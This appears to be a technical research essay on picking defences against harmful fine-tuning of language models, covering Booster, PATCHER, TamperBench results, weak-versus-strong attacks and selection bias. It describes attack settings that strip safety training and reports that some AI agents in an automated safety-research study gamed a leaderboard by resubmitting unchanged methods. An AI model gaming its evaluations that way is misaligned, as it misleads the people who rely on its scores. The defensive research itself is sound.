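That is 7.5% of the 36,000 runs needed to sweep every candidate. With one test per run, the total is about 360 GPU-hours instead of 4,800. The embedding attack would use nearly half of the first stage's compute, so a developer might run it only on the finalists.

The plan works only if the low-compute attack and the full sweep rank the candidates similarly. Suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution across the 100 candidates. If the scores are uncorrelated, the best candidate under the full sweep has a 5% chance of reaching the final five. With a correlation of 0.5 the chance is about one in three, with 0.8 about 70%, and with 0.9 about 85%. Missing the best candidate may not matter much if one of the finalists is nearly as good.

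The risk is probably greater than these figures suggest, because the errors may not be random. If some candidates resist only attacks that are short or use standard settings, the first stage will favour them, and all five finalists could share that weakness. The full sweep would then reveal the weakness, but not that the first stage had eliminated a better candidate.

A developer can check for this by running the full sweep on five randomly chosen rejected candidates. This adds 1,800 runs and brings the total to 4,500, an eighth of the runs needed to sweep all 100 candidates. If one of the rejected five beats the finalists, the screen is not selecting for durability under strong attacks. If none does, the result is only moderately reassuring, because a sample of five out of 95 could easily miss a single good candidate. A more direct check is to run both stages on about ten varied candidates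 and compare the rankings before using the screen on the rest.

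## Choosing a defence by its attack score

A developer who attacks every candidate defence and picks the one with the lowest score may not end up with a more durable model. In a small experiment, Hossain and colleagues used one attack to choose the settings of two defences, then attacked the chosen models again with the same attack and with a much stronger one. The chosen settings did better against the attack used to choose them but gave practically no protection against the stronger one.

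### Tuning against a weak attack

The two defences were Booster and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. Researchers designed several of the defences in TamperBench with weaker attackers in mind, so Hossain's team made a weak version of the LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At 16 examples a step, its longest run shows the model about 20 harmful examples, while the full-strength attack can show it more than 16,000, counting repeats.

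For Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they first chose the most effective weak attack they could find on the undefended model. They then ran that same attack against 30 settings of each defence and kept the setting with the lowest StrongREJECT score afterwards. Finally, they searched again for the most effective weak and strong attacks on the model defended with that setting.

Tuning helped against the weak attack, but unevenly. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR-V's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. From context, the higher scores seem to be for the defences at their default settings rather than for the undefended models, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

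Under the strong attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82, tuned or not. Harmful LoRA training had brought the undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.81 and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.83.

Selection also improved capability, although the score did not include it. In five of six cases, the tuned defence lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by less than the default settings did. Booster's accuracy loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 percentage points to 8, and TAR-V's loss on Llama-3-8B fell from 13 to 7. The defaults came from papers that used other models, so a search on the model being defended could probably find settings that were more effective and reduced accuracy less. But 8 points is still almost a fifth of the undefended model's accuracy of about 45%, which is a lot to lose for a defence that a strong attack defeats.

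The result on Qwen3-8B could still matter to a company that sells fine-tuning and keeps its weights private. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed *Booster* for that setting, where the company's control over training makes a short attack with 2% harmful examples realistic. But the customer still chooses how to word those examples, and jailbreak-tuning, with the same 2% share, was usually the most damaging attack in the February version of TamperBench.

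### How Booster works

Huang and colleagues first compared two ways of fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2 model. Training on harmful examples quickly lowered its loss on harmful answers and made it more harmful. Training on SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, slightly raised that loss and hardly changed the model's behaviour. They concluded that a defence should make the loss on harmful answers fall more slowly during an attack.

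Booster therefore minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

$w$ is the model's weights, $f$ is the loss on refusals and $h$ is the loss on harmful answers. The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss from one simulated step of length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets how much that drop counts.

Each training step needs three gradients: one on a batch of refusals, one on a batch of harmful answers, and one on the same harmful answers after the simulated attack step. With $w'$ for the weights after that step, the update follows

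$$\nabla f(w) + \lambda\,[\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')].$$

This leaves out how a change in $w$ would alter the direction of the simulated step. Including that effect would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The omission matters little when $\alpha$ is small, and the update still shrinks the harmful gradient.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that nothing maintains such protection once an attacker has moved far enough from the released weights. An attack with 64 steps and 20 harmful examples may end before it gets that far. This would explain the TamperBench results, though Hossain and colleagues did not measure gradients during their attacks. Their search could also vary $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.5, so it could tune the simulated step length to the weak attack.

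### Luck and weak attacks

The lowest score in a search can be too low because of luck. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the lowest of 50 such scores is 2.25 standard deviations below the true value:

$$2.25 \times 0.05 \approx 0.11.$$

The winning candidate therefore looks 0.11 better than it is, even though it is no better than the other 49. Averaging five seeds per candidate reduces the standard deviation to 0.022 and the expected error to 0.05.

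Real candidates differ in their true scores, which makes the problem less severe. If those scores also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner of a single-seed comparison will look about 0.16 better than the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real. Scoring the winner again in new runs gives an unbiased estimate, because the errors in those runs did not affect the choice. Rescoring only the winner takes far fewer runs than adding seeds for all 50 candidates.

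Hossain and colleagues measured the chosen model in a new search, so lucky selection probably explains little of Booster's drop from 0.56 to 0.07. They don't mention repeating runs with different random seeds, so the smaller improvements are less certain.

The score can also be too low because the selection attack is weaker than the attack that matters. Let $r(c)$ be the harmfulness of candidate $c$ after the real attack, $g(c)$ the amount by which the selection attack falls short of it, and $\varepsilon$ the error due to luck. The measured score is

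$$s(c) = r(c) - g(c) + \varepsilon.$$

More seeds shrink $\varepsilon$ but do nothing to $g(c)$. A thousand seeds would only have measured Booster's 0.07 more precisely.

If the shortfall $g(c)$ were the same for every candidate, the scores would be too low but the ranking would be right. But on Qwen3-8B, the shortfall was at least 0.75 for the tuned Booster and seems to have been much smaller before tuning. Choosing the candidate with the lowest $s(c)$ can therefore mean choosing the one on which the selection attack works worst. Trying more candidates can make this worse, because a larger set is more likely to include one with a large shortfall.

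Using only the strongest attack isn't a complete answer either, because when every configuration scores 0.82 or more, the differences between them are mostly noise. A developer could use several attacks of increasing strength and record which ones each candidate survives.

### Training against longer attacks

If Booster fails because it simulates too little of the attack, a longer simulation might help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence based on this idea. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both with and without that change, by minimising

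$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on refusals, and $\alpha$, which now weights the two terms, is 0.5. After 1,000 steps, PATCHER attacks the improved model to get a new $\delta$, and repeats the cycle 15 times.

Reusing each $\delta$ saves most of the computation. The full procedure takes 4,500 attack steps, whereas a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. The researchers found that PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, while Booster took 3.32 times as long.

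The researchers varied the length of the simulated attack and tested each model with a longer real attack, 2,000 steps by default. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly beyond that.

They support the approach with a bound on the relative error $\sigma$ between the gradient PATCHER uses and the ideal gradient for resisting the real attack:

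$$\sigma \le \eta\,\bigl[M_-T_{\text{test}} + M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\bigr] + O(\eta^2).$$

$T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their gradients. A longer simulation reduces the last term in the brackets. But for a 2,000-step attack, lengthening the simulation from 50 steps to 300 reduces the difference in length only from 1,950 steps to 1,700, or 13%, and leaves the other term unchanged. The bound is a reason to try longer simulations, but it doesn't explain such a large improvement.

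The held-out tests are more informative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PATCHER, using harmful answers from BeaverTails in the simulated attacks. By default, the real attack then trained all the weights on 200 other BeaverTails examples and 800 mathematics problems. The other attacks below change one or two features of this default. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge gave the model's answer the top harmfulness grade, averaged over three sets of test prompts.

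| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Default, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful data from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| Harmful data from Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| RMSProp optimiser | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Muon optimiser | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 73.9 | 63.3 |
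| 200 steps of gradient ascent on refusals, then fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.1 |
| Preference training ($\beta = 0.5$), then fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.1 |

PATCHER's 30-point advantage in the default test shrinks to between 9 and 16 points when the attacker uses Toxic-DPO data, a higher learning rate, RMSProp or this form of LoRA. The advantage disappears in the last two rows, where the attacker first trains the model away from its own refusals or trains it to prefer harmful answers to them. The first three rows average five seeds. For every other attack, the paper gives a single figure with no spread, so the difference in the last row could easily be chance.

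Some of the protection did carry over to quite different tests. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the default attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B was 56.4% with PATCHER and 90.7% with ordinary safety training. GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a prompt, succeeded on 15.0% of requests against Qwen2.5-1.5B with PATCHER and 53.5% with ordinary safety training. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, succeeded on 53.5% and 95.5% respectively.

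The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the judge. The table uses grades from Qwen3-Max. With four other language models as judges, PATCHER still came first in the default test, but its average advantage over ordinary safety training was only 3 to 6 points. A person who labelled a sample of the answers agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" labels. The order of the defences therefore seems more reliable than the size of the advantage.

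### A protocol for selection

Before running any attacks, the developer needs a reference model with the same safety data and amount of training as the candidates but no defence. In the PATCHER experiments, ordinary safety training beat Vaccine and TAR in most tests. Vaccine did better than TAR, so comparing only the defences could have made Vaccine look useful. The reference also helps identify weak attacks. Under Muon, PATCHER scored 4.0%, but ordinary safety training scored only 7.1%, so the attack was weak even against a model without a defence.

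Comparison with a reference model can also correct a wrong explanation for a defended model's poor performance. After LoRA training at the lower learning rate, PATCHER models solved 16.6% to 20.0% of problems on a mathematics test, compared with 29.6% after full-parameter training. The researchers suggest that training a model to withstand changes to its weights may also stop LoRA from teaching it useful skills. But models with ordinary safety training solved only 16.0% after the same LoRA training, so the defence may not be the cause. In TamperBench, the defence CTRL left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.08. Hossain and colleagues then trained the model on the same data without CTRL's rewriting method and got 0.03, which suggests that the data or training settings caused the low score.

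Candidates should also have to meet a capability floor, like the limit that TAR would have failed, before the developer attacks them. The tuning experiment in TamperBench scored only harmfulness, so the improvement in capability was luck. At default settings, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, slightly below guessing. A floor would have removed both defences before any attack. A floor that allowed at most a 10% loss of capability would also have removed the tuned Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

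The attacks used to choose a defence should be separate from those used to check it, and they should differ by more than new examples from the same dataset. PATCHER's default test used new BeaverTails examples and showed a 30-point advantage that mostly didn't carry over to other attacks. The held-out attacks should vary what an attacker can easily change, such as the source of the data, the learning rate, the loss and the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training. If the developer uses results from the held-out attacks to choose between defences, those attacks become part of the selection, and the final score has to come from others.

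Repeating a test with several seeds guards against luck, and the re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR showed how much a result can change between seeds. If the developer will release the exact weights under test, repeating the attack is enough. If the developer plans to apply the winning recipe to a larger model, they also need to repeat the defence training, because an unreliable recipe can produce one good model by luck.

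Each finalist then needs a fresh attack sweep, and the evidence suggests that it should go beyond the limits of the attack used for selection. On Qwen3-8B, a new search within the weak attack's limits left Booster at 0.07, while the strong attack broke it. For PATCHER, raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ increased the attack's success rate from 20.9% to 64.4%. An attacker with the weights could find the higher learning rate by trying a few values.

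The developer should be willing to choose no defence. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct under TamperBench's strong attack, the undefended model was the sensible choice because Booster lowered capability and gave almost no protection. A developer who always picked the lowest-scoring defence would have used one anyway.

### Automated searches for safety recipes

The tuning experiment by Hossain and colleagues is an automated search scored by a fine-tuning attack, although it only varied the settings of two existing methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents much more freedom but used a different kind of score. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed new training methods, wrote the code and trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time. Five agents worked in parallel on each of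 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, for up to 48 hours. They shared their results and code on a leaderboard.

The score came from three to five safety benchmarks run on the newly trained model. For each benchmark $b$, where a perfect score is 1, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

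They ranked methods by the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if a method fails to improve on even one benchmark. A method also failed if it left the model clearly less capable than the original on a test of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The jailbreak benchmarks used three kinds of altered prompt. The score therefore measured how the model behaved with its weights fixed, and a method could rank first even if a few steps of harmful fine-tuning would undo it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) likewise judged an automated agent for safety fine-tuning by how often the resulting models failed targeted safety tests.

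Chen and colleagues took several precautions that would also suit a search scored by attacks. They hid one of the benchmarks from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained baseline on it for all ten problems. To choose a method for further testing, they picked the one with the best hidden score from among the leaders. Because this made the hidden benchmark part of the selection, they relied on Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations, for an independent test. The chosen methods did better than the baseline in almost all of these audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The results of searches that used only one benchmark did not generalise.

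Luck still affected the results. The best method for each problem was chosen from roughly 150, which the researchers say biases its score upwards. This bias also complicates their finding that the agents beat human researchers, who contributed only 30 ideas across seven problems and could not revise them after seeing results. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The researchers found cheating of this and other kinds in 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded attempts and excluded those attempts.

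A geometric mean could also work for attack scores, with the undefended model as the baseline. The tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B would get no credit for its 0.07 under the weak attack, because its score under the strong attack was no better than the undefended model's. The rule is strict, and noise in the scores could drop a candidate to zero on an attack where it was slightly better than the baseline.

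The main obstacle is compute. If a full attack sweep takes 48 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, it might take 12 on a 2-billion-parameter model, while the agents needed only half an hour to train each candidate. A short attack would therefore be tempting in a search over 150 methods, but TamperBench's selection went wrong when it used one. One compromise is to show the agents only the short attack's score, run stronger attacks on the highest-scoring methods, and withhold those results so that the agents can't tune their methods to them.
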